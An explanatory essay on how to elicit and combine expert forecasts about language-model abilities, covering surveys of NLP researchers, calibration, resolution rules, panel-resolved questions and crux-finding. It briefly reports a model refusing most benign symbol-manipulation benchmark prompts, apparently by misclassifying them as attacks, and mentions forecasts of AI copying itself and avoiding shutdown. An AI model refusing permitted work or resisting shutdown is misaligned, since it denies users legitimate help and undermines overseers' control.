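# Combining expert judgment when specialists disagree about what language models can do

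## What AI experts disagree about, and what it means to combine their views

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgments about something not yet known, usually as probabilities or ranges. Aggregation combines several experts' judgments into one. Governments need both when they have to act before the facts are known, as they do with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Specialists give very different forecasts of what these models will do in a few years. They also disagree about whether today's models understand or reason, even though anyone can try them.

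*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured the dispute about understanding by surveying researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked them whether they agreed with some thirty contested statements. The results cover 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Two thirds of the respondents were men, 58% came from the United States and 73% worked in academia.

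One statement read, "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..." Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field ought to use it.

The statement concerns some possible model, with as much data and computing power as it needs, so a respondent who thought that GPT-3, a prominent model of the time, understood nothing could still agree. Understanding in any non-trivial sense was also enough. Michael and colleagues label the item "LMs understand language" in their charts, which drops the "could", but respondents saw only the full statement. Agreement varied by region and gender, from 61% in the United States to 31% in Europe, and from 58% among men to 37% among women. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only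 35% of the membership of the field's main association, so the overall figure of 51% partly reflects who responded.

Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their average guess on understanding was 49%, which was nearly right, but they were much further off on other statements. They expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did. They also guessed 47% for the claim that text-only tests can in principle measure understanding, which 36% accepted. A policymaker who had asked a few well-connected researchers what "the field" believed about scaling would probably have gotten a figure nearly three times too high.

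The 2022 split predates the models of late 2026 and should not be read as a description of them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Progress in software has been fast too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long a skilled human would need, and measures the task length at which a leading model succeeds half the time. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI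 People Are Directionally Correct*, that length has doubled about every seven months overall since 2019, but every three or four months since 2024.

### Where specialists stand on understanding and reasoning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a careful sceptical case in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). Mitchell accepts that language models win gold medals at mathematical olympiads and help to solve long-standing problems, but disputes what can be inferred from these successes. A person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do a school exercise, whereas a model may fail at one. Mitchell's example is a word problem about someone who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small, which doesn't change the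 answer. Irrelevant additions like this made several models do much worse.

Mitchell attributes the unevenness to how the models learn. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, while humans seek out information, act on the world and care about the results. Mitchell also thinks that the usual tests overstate the models' abilities. Test items may have been in the training data. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason, like the image classifier that tended to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Bar exams, too, are designed for humans, on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet.

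Much of this evidence comes from older systems, and the essay predates the Riemann proof. The proof does not refute its argument, because Mitchell never denied that models can do very hard things. The claim most open to refutation is that strange failures have persisted as the systems progressed, which researchers can check on every new model. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) give this claim some support in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They collect failures across many kinds of reasoning and find that newer models pass many standard tests that GPT-3 failed but remain brittle to slight changes in wording. They leave open whether the models reason in a human-like way.

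Four scholars at the University of California San Diego took the opposite view in a Comment for *Nature* in February 2026. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the university, they begin by ruling out some requirements. General intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either. Making things up does not disqualify a model, because humans have false memories and biases. A working body is not essential either, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

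The four sort the remaining evidence, which is the kind people use to judge one another, into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several domains. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the best models had already reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would rule out nearly all humans.

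In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) dispute the sceptical argument that a system trained merely to predict words must be reciting memorised patterns. They reply that we cannot infer from a simple training goal what procedures a network has developed to meet it, and that researchers who look inside the networks have found circuits that carry out symbolic reasoning in several steps. They do not claim that models think as humans do.

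These positions overlap too much to form two camps. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying both that a network which predicts text well is learning a model of the world and that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that systems trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Mitchell and the San Diego group seem to agree on much of the evidence, and both describe machine intelligence as alien. They disagree about whether intelligence requires human-like consistency or whether such consistency is just a feature of human intelligence.

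In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers about what they mean by "intelligence". Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected complete answers from 303 people in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. Respondents widely agreed on three criteria, with 86% choosing generalisation (success with new types of data and situations), 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning. Only 29% agreed that the systems of the time were intelligent, and for each of the three criteria, more than half said the systems lacked it.

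People who chose much the same criteria for intelligence still disagreed about whether the systems were intelligent. About 56% of students said they were, while about 77% of senior researchers said they were not. The 16% of respondents who wanted to build intelligent technology were more likely than the others to think it already existed. Højer and colleagues cannot tell whether these groups understood "reasoning" differently or saw different evidence of it. 62% of respondents thought no adequate test of intelligence existed.

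Højer and colleagues also report that only 36% said the systems lacked understanding, and they read this as a change since the even split of 2022. The comparison is weak because Michael and colleagues had asked whether some future text-only model could understand, whereas Højer and colleagues asked people to tick what current systems lacked from a list. People who left a box unticked did not necessarily think the systems had that trait. For example, 47% left "embodiment" unticked, though presumably few of them believed that ChatGPT had a body.

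### Stating and combining judgments

Verdicts such as "intelligent" are hard to combine, so organisers of an elicitation usually ask for numbers, such as the probability that a specific event will happen. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams notes that this happened in July 2025.

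Experts can forecast an unknown quantity by giving quantiles, which are values they think the truth will fall below with a stated probability. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's measure of task length for the end of the year. Cotra's 20% quantile was about 15 hours, the 50% quantile (the median) was 24 hours, and the 80% quantile was about 40 hours. This meant Cotra saw a one in five chance that the figure would be below 15 hours and a one in five chance that it would be above 40. The best model at the time measured about five hours. Seven weeks later a new model had reached about twelve, and Cotra (2026) called the forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

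Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. An expert who gives 80% to each of twenty claims is well calibrated if about sixteen prove true, and overconfident if only ten do. A single outcome is little evidence of calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of a hundred events should expect two or three of them to happen. The olympiad result therefore counts against the superforecasters but doesn't show that they forecast poorly in general.

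To measure calibration, organisers need calibration questions, whose answers they already know or soon will. The Metasurvey happened to include something similar, because respondents' guesses about their colleagues could be checked once the survey closed. Respondents who felt completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, more than any other group. Those who felt only slightly confident did best, at 18.5 points. The gap is small, but it is no reason to give more weight to confident respondents. However, these questions tested knowledge of other researchers, not of language models.

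Suppose three experts put 10%, 30% and 80% on the same event. Mathematical aggregation applies a formula to the three numbers. With equal weighting, the average is 40%. Roger Cooke's Classical Model would instead weight the experts by their scores on calibration questions. In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk until they can state a common view. The San Diego group did this informally, reaching its joint conclusion after about a year of discussion across several disciplines. Averaging leaves the original three numbers on record. A joint statement may rest on better arguments, but it doesn't show how far apart the members began or who gave way to whom.

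### Four sources of disagreement

Neither method can do much about a disagreement over the meaning of words, such as the one the Riemann proof has already produced. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve "proof" for something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. The Lean community uses the word for a chain of valid steps. The two sides could agree on every line of the code and still answer "Has AI proved the Riemann hypothesis?" differently, and an average of their answers would not estimate anything. The Metasurvey's 51% has some of the same problem, because nobody knows how many senses of "understand" its respondents used. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that discussions of the subject without working definitions risk incoherence. One can accept that advice without sharing Bender's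 view that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. An organiser has to fix the meaning of the target question, the one whose answer the policymaker needs, before asking anyone for a number.

Experts may also know different things. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A METR evaluator and a university professor asked about the pace of AI research would therefore base their answers on different evidence. Combining their views can help a good deal, because discussion spreads what each person knows, and even a plain average gives each person's knowledge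 some influence. Averaging works less well when one expert in ten has seen the decisive evidence and isn't allowed to describe it, because that expert's view then gets only a tenth of the weight.

Some disagreements survive when everyone has the same evidence. Keller and Eisenmann describe one about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that this person expects chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust, and Ullman concluded that such models probably lacked theory of mind. Pi and colleagues later examined errors on these altered tests and instead attributed many of them to the models' failure to work out that people can see what is in a transparent bag. When they stated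 this explicitly in the test, many of the errors disappeared.

Pi and colleagues made progress by running a new experiment, which averaging opinions could not have replaced. Full access to the evidence does not guarantee agreement either. METR reports that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

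Pooling still has some use in such cases, because it cancels errors that point in different directions and shows policymakers how widely informed readings vary. It does not remove errors that everyone shares. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 80 participants read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and tried to identify which parts of it depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When a large majority chose the same answer to a question, that answer was right more often, but still only 40% of the time.

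Predictions are the expert views best suited to being combined, because events eventually show whose were closer. They are also a growing part of the dispute. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues that the strongest sceptical arguments no longer dispute the direction in which AI is heading, only the speed and scale of the change. Surveys of AI timelines cover disagreements of this kind, as does the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects experts' forecasts.

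Forecasts need a definite result to be compared with. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cotra's account of the twelve-hour estimate shows how this happens. The leading model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, few of the tasks were very long, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If one expert had predicted 10 hours for that model and another 50, both could have claimed to be right.

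## Turning a dispute about understanding into questions with answers

To get past a word like "understand", the organiser has to find out what the policymaker needs to know, and put it in terms that a test or a count can settle. The work goes roughly like this:

1. State the decision that someone has to make.
2. Work out what about the model's abilities would change that decision.
3. Replace the contested word with something that both sides could watch the model do or fail to do.
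4. Write the resolution rule before anyone forecasts: who will settle the question, with what data, by what date, and what happens if the data never appear.
5. Try the wording on people from both camps and ask what they took it to mean.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a resolution rule. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs LEAP, asked panelists how well AI systems would score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI settles the question by reporting the scores. If Epoch stops reporting them, FRI will consult at least three outside specialists in testing models. If the problems change, FRI will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If the problems leaked into training data and substantially raised a score, FRI may adjust or disqualify the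 result. Forecasters still have to guess how large an adjustment would be, but they know far more than most survey respondents about what they are forecasting.

### From "does the model reason?" to three numbers

Suppose a benefits agency is deciding whether a language model may settle routine claims without a caseworker checking each one. One adviser thinks the model reasons, while another thinks it matches patterns and will go wrong when a claim looks unfamiliar. The agency doesn't need to know who is right about reasoning in general. But claimants describe the same circumstances in very different ways, and the agency would keep having caseworkers check each claim if odd wording could change a decision. So it can ask how far the model's accuracy falls when someone alters familiar cases without changing the right answer.

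Researchers have often measured this in mathematics. For *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from AIME, an American competition for school students, and disguised them in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or weaving two problems together. They told the model how to undo each disguise. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, two smaller models that anyone can download.

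Golikov and colleagues found that Claude 4.6 Opus had refused to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as attacks, so its 52% loss is not clear evidence that its reasoning collapsed. A forecaster who expected Claude to reason well through the disguises would have lost to one who expected it to fail, though neither had considered refusals. The resolution rule therefore has to cover them. The agency might count refusals separately, since a refusal sends the claim to a caseworker and takes time, while a wrong decision costs the claimant money.

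The average also obscures large differences between layouts. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text snaked across the page in rows, but only 65% when it snaked up and down in columns. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses the worst case instead. It starts from problems that a model always solves, then applies several kinds of rewriting, such as rephrasing, typing errors and distracting details. The model's success on a problem counts as "robust" if no kind of rewriting lowers its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and as "spurious" if any kind lowers it by 25 or more. An organiser could use these thresholds, but would have to decide what happens to a forecast when the result falls between them.

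The size of the alteration matters as well as the kind. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades each kind by severity, for instance by adding increasing amounts of text that is on topic but inessential. Adding two sentences to a claim is a different test from adding ten pages, and experts who picture different amounts will give different forecasts.

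Specialists also have to choose what to count. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school mathematics problems that differ only in the characters' names or in how the numbers appear ("$5" or "5 dollars"). It counts a "flip" whenever a model solves the original and fails the variant. Suppose a model decides 100 benefits claims, and rewording them makes six right decisions wrong and five wrong decisions right. Accuracy falls by only one point, but the wording changed the outcome for eleven claimants, which should probably matter more to a benefits agency.

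The agency might then ask its experts: "In December 2027 an outside auditor will take 1,000 past claims that the model decides correctly and rewrite each in the four ways listed here. What percentage will the model decide wrongly in at least one rewritten version? The auditor will report refusals separately." Two experts who disagree about whether the model reasons can both answer this narrower question.

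A second question raised by the same dispute is whether a model notices mistakes. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted errors in written working that a model had to continue. A mathematical error cut accuracy by 18% on average, but by 58% for the small Ministral 3B, 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for the large Qwen3 235B. The agency could plant errors in caseworkers' notes and count how often the model carries them through to its decision.

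A third question is whether the model recognizes when a problem has no solution. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* includes problems with an added premise that contradicts the rest, where the correct response is to report that no solution exists. The agency's equivalent would be a claim whose dates cannot all be true. A model might do well on reworded claims and badly on contradictory ones, and an expert asked only about "reasoning" would have to average the two privately.

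### What the translation loses

A sceptic can accept all three numbers and still deny that the model reasons, on the grounds that right answers don't show how the model reached them. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) gives this objection some support. It reports that when the wording of problems changed, smaller models stayed reasonably accurate but their written explanations didn't keep the same meaning. One of its measures, the overlap in words between two explanations, is crude because two sound explanations can share few words. But the objection doesn't depend on that study. It also matters in practice, as Melanie Mitchell's worries about training data illustrate. Once researchers publish a set of altered problems, developers can train on them, and a small drop in accuracy may then show only that the model was trained on those problems.

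I think replacing a general ability with a list of tests loses more than this, because people who ask whether a model reasons often want to know how it will behave in cases nobody thought to test.

Someone who knows the benefit rules can usually handle a new kind of claim, but a good score on four kinds of rewriting doesn't show that a model can. The agency can partly make up for this by letting the sceptical adviser write the altered claims and keep them sealed until the day of the test. The other adviser then has to forecast how the model will do on the hardest cases an opponent can devise.

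Optimists can also object to the AIME experiment. Some of its disguises broke words into single characters, and Golikov and colleagues note that this disrupts the chunks of text that models process. Failures on those problems may reflect difficulty reading the text more than poor reasoning.

It helps to ask both sides, before the test, what result would change their minds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) did this with researchers who disagreed about whether AI was on a clear path to automating their own work, and collected milestones to watch for. A sceptic who replies that no score would count may still be right about reasoning, but the agency will know that its test won't settle that disagreement. It can still ask the sceptic to forecast the score.

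It is important to test a question's wording because people tend to read a vague phrase in a way that suits their expectations. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Experts who gave high probabilities tended to count any case where AI meaningfully sped up joint work with humans. Those who gave low ones tended to read the phrase more strictly, and one pointed to the requirement that the contribution be unlikely without AI. On a question about "AI-discovered" drugs, one respondent wondered whether long-established statistical methods counted. Some of the variation in the forecasts therefore came from differing definitions. LEAP could detect this because it asked people to write down their reasons.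 An organiser who does the same in a small pilot can fix the wording before the main round.

### Evidence of progress on eight limitations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has taken a similar approach to the much broader question of what stops AI systems from automating most cognitive labour. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues drew on published research, expert interviews and an internal workshop to identify eight limitations of the systems of September 2025. For each limitation, they assessed the evidence of progress so far and suggested what further evidence would be relevant.

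AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (October 2025), groups the eight under six headings. One is performance on tasks whose results are hard to check, where a model winning an essay prize would be evidence of progress. Another is long tasks, for which AISI recommends following METR's measurements and checking whether the trend holds outside software. For messy, realistic environments, AISI points to field trials, such as one in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine and the business made no profit. Reliability can be measured with benchmarks for invented facts and for long chains of reasoning. For adaptability, or learning on the job, a sign of progress would be a technique that lets models update themselves and works outside the laboratory. For original insight, AISI suggests looking at how often AI-generated hypotheses prove correct and whether top journals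 accept papers written by AI.

These are useful sources of evidence, but most still need a resolution rule. Two experts could agree that higher success rates for AI hypotheses would be evidence of insight, yet disagree about how much higher the rates must be, in which science, and who chose the hypotheses. "Papers written by AI" has the same problem as "AI-discovered" drugs. The essay prize is closest to ready because judges announce a winner, but someone would have to name the prize and establish how much a human had edited the essay.

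The choice of experts also shaped the list. AISI mostly interviewed people who expect making language models larger to be enough to reach general intelligence, and it warns that the report does not represent the full range of expert opinion. Someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken might have named other limitations or rejected some of the proposed evidence.

Any list of indicators goes out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends indicators that decision-makers can observe and act on, and measures "fluid intelligence" by scores on problems unlike those in the training data. Its status column put the best models well below experts on FrontierMath and other tests of novel problems, but that was months before the Riemann proof. An organiser can keep the indicator but should update the status column just before the experts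 see it, because out-of-date background information can lower their forecasts.

### Questions that a panel will settle

For some abilities no measurement exists that both sides would accept. An organiser can then use a panel-resolved question, which a group of experts will settle later by giving their opinion. In August and September 2025 LEAP asked 277 experts to forecast what share of its expert panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that each of seven shortcomings was "a serious cognitive limitation" of the best AI systems. The list came from shortcomings that panelists had themselves named earlier. LEAP reported these forecasts:

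| Limitation | Median forecast of the share agreeing | Range of the middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what one doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Limited ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
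| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

The 30% for shallow reasoning means that the median expert expected 30% of the panel to call shallow reasoning a serious limitation at the end of 2030. It is neither the probability that models will reason shallowly in 2030 nor the share of experts who thought so in 2025.

The panel's answers in 2030 will depend partly on what the systems can do by then, but also on who is still on the panel and what panelists have come to regard as serious. If models improve greatly and people's demands rise just as fast, the share may hardly move. In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts expected superhuman performance in closed domains such as mathematics and code, but thought that informal reasoning about the open world would remain hard. Separate measurable questions about each might be better.

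When a panel's opinion decides the answer to a question, the question cannot test whether the panel is right. Suppose that in 2030 most panelists wrongly believe that shallow reasoning is no longer a problem. A forecaster who expected this mistake would score well, while one who judged the models correctly and expected the panel to do the same would score badly. Such questions are poor calibration questions for knowledge of AI because they measure how well forecasters predict the panel, much as the 2022 survey of language researchers measured how well respondents guessed their colleagues' views.

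FRI's own report shows how easily people confuse a forecast of opinion with a forecast of events. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would at that point choose each scenario as the best match. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and AI can write a prize-worthy novel. On average, respondents forecast that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". But when FRI released the report on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely resembling the rapid scenario.

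*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. By 2 December the institute had corrected the text, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

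Two experts can give a survey the same answer even though one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. Suppose the first expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it didn't. The average share this expert expects is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. The second expert sees only a 5% chance of rapid progress, but thinks that 21% of the panel would choose "rapid" even without it. This expert expects 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 21%, which is also about 24%. If they had reported the single most likely share instead of the average, they would have written 10% and 21%, so the expert who thinks rapid progress is more likely would have given the lower number.

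In the discussion below the post, one of the report's authors defended the design on the grounds that settling the question by a later vote lets FRI reward accurate forecasts on a subject that has no measurement, and draws on the judgment of a whole panel. Those are good reasons to include the question, but the organiser also needs to ask for the expert's own probability. If LEAP had asked separately for the chance of rapid progress and for the vote expected in each case, nobody would have had to guess which number a respondent meant.

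The critic also thought the "slow progress" scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option, and worried that it would pull answers upward. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The LEAP author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Each scenario also bundled software, novels, research and robots together, so someone who expected AI to be excellent at programming but robots to remain clumsy had to decide privately which mattered more.

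Wording and format can greatly change people's answers. The forum post cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) on human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as lightning strikes for comparison, it was 1 in 15 million. Mistakes are also hard to fix in a panel that runs for years, because new wording breaks the comparison with earlier answers. LEAP has begun to make such comparisons. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an eighth wave that repeated a question from the first.

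### Finding questions that would change minds

Even a clear question is of little use if no answer to it would change anyone's mind. A crux is a question whose answer would change the minds of one or both sides in a dispute. FRI has tested two ways of finding cruxes in disputes about the danger AI poses to humanity, and both would work just as well for a dispute about reasoning.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, at least 10% likely, that would change that estimate a lot. Some events were conditional on earlier ones, which gives the method its name. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution rules. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will, among other things, keep at least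 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then supplied the numbers needed to value each question: the probability of a "yes", and the probability of the final outcome after a "yes" and after a "no". Suppose an adviser to the benefits agency sees a 40% chance that the model will pass its final audit. The adviser thinks a trial on reworded claims is equally likely to go well or badly, and would raise that estimate to 60% after a good trial or lower it to 20% after a bad one. The expected size of the change is 20 percentage points.

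Now suppose the adviser sees a 2% chance that another country's agency will report a year of flawless decisions. Such a report would raise the adviser's estimate from 40% to 90%, and its absence would lower it to about 39%. The expected change is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1, or about 2 points, so a dramatic but very unlikely event makes a poor crux.

McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by a percentage of the maximum possible value, to adjust for how far each forecaster's estimate could move. In the simple version used here, the maximum is what the adviser would gain from learning the audit's result in advance. The adviser's estimate would rise by 60 points with a probability of 40%, or fall by 40 points with a probability of 60%, for an expected change of 48 points. The trial on reworded claims is worth 20 points, or about 42% of that maximum.

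Real questions about extinction did far worse. The best of those compared, about AI causing large-scale deaths and drawing an ineffectual response, reached 6.34% of the maximum. Still, nine of the 13 interview-based questions scored higher than all ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average. The platforms weren't trying to find cruxes, so they were an easy standard to beat. The values also rest on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

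A large change in an adviser's estimate isn't always useful to a policymaker. If the agency will approve the model only when the chance of passing the audit exceeds 50%, the trial on reworded claims matters because a good result would raise the adviser's estimate from 40% to 60%. Another question might move the estimate to either 5% or 45%. If those two answers were equally likely, the expected change would be the same, but the agency would reject the model either way.

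When two camps disagree, an organiser may want to know how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between them. Say an optimist gives the model a 70% chance of passing and a sceptic gives it 20%, a gap of 50 points. After a good trial they would move to 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points, and after a bad one they would move to 55% and 10%, a gap of 45. The optimist puts the chance of a good trial at 60% and the sceptic puts it at 20%. Using the midpoint, 40%, the expected gap is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 45, or 35 points, so the trial should narrow the gap by 15 points. The expected reduction is 10 points using the sceptic's probability and 20 using the optimist's.

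The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were domain experts, recruited through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

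Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. The institute adds that no single question is likely to narrow the gap much between people who disagree strongly, because if one could, they would already disagree less.

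The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers could keep AI systems' goals in line with human ones, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Many measures of progress in AI capabilities would have done little to change either group's view. A government could therefore get good answers to its questions about how well models reason and find that its advisers on catastrophic risk still disagreed almost as much as before.

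## Choosing experts and reading past surveys of them

Once the questions are ready, the organiser has to decide whom to ask. No single profession studies what language models can do in the way that seismologists study earthquakes, and each group with a claim to expertise knows only part of the subject.

Developers at AI companies know about unreleased models, planned training runs and unpublished failures, so they probably have the best idea of what next year's models will do. But their salaries, and often their shares, depend on the technology's success, and they may be unable to explain a forecast without revealing a secret. Many also use models mostly for programming, where progress has been fast, which could make them too optimistic about other work.

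Academic computer scientists are freer to criticise a product, and the older ones have watched several promising approaches stall. But they mostly study leading models from the outside. According to the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), these models are too large and expensive for universities to develop.

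Cognitive scientists are used to studying subjects, such as infants and animals, that may do the right thing for the wrong reason. Tomer Ullman's test with a transparent bag of popcorn comes from that tradition. These scientists can tell an organiser whether a test measures what it seems to measure, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly models will improve. Evaluators, such as the staff of METR and AISI, run the same tests on many models and learn where the tests fail. They often depend on companies for early access to models, and they know most about the abilities they have chosen to measure.

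Superforecasters are good at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, but few have worked on the technology. AI researchers know the technology but tend to be weaker at forecasting. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on progress.

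The right mix of experts depends on the question. To forecast how many reworded claims a model will decide wrongly in December 2027, the benefits agency needs evaluators who have run such tests, developers who know what models are coming, a few good forecasters, and some caseworkers who know how claimants write. A philosopher of mind would add little to this forecast but a good deal to a panel on whether models understand.

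The exact mix of experts may matter less than one would expect. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. But each group had roughly 70 to 120 members, so moderate differences could easily have gone undetected. LEAP also has no separate category for cognitive scientists or evaluators.

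### How a panel becomes unrepresentative

LEAP is a useful case because the Forecasting Research Institute described in detail whom it invited and who answered. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, and researchers at think tanks. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, 119 worked in policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, and 68 were economists. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and a sample of 1,400 members of the American public.

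Most of the experts on the institute's lists never took part. It had listed 1,640 people from industry, of whom 57 completed a survey, or about 3.5%. For policy researchers the figure was 96 of 881, or 11%. Those who did answer differed from the people the institute had set out to represent:

| Characteristic | Target group | First-wave respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
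| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about the dangers of AI. The institute's broad definition covers anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, so the 28% includes people who would not call themselves members. Even so, this group's share of respondents was twice what it should have been, while the share employed by leading labs was less than half what it should have been.

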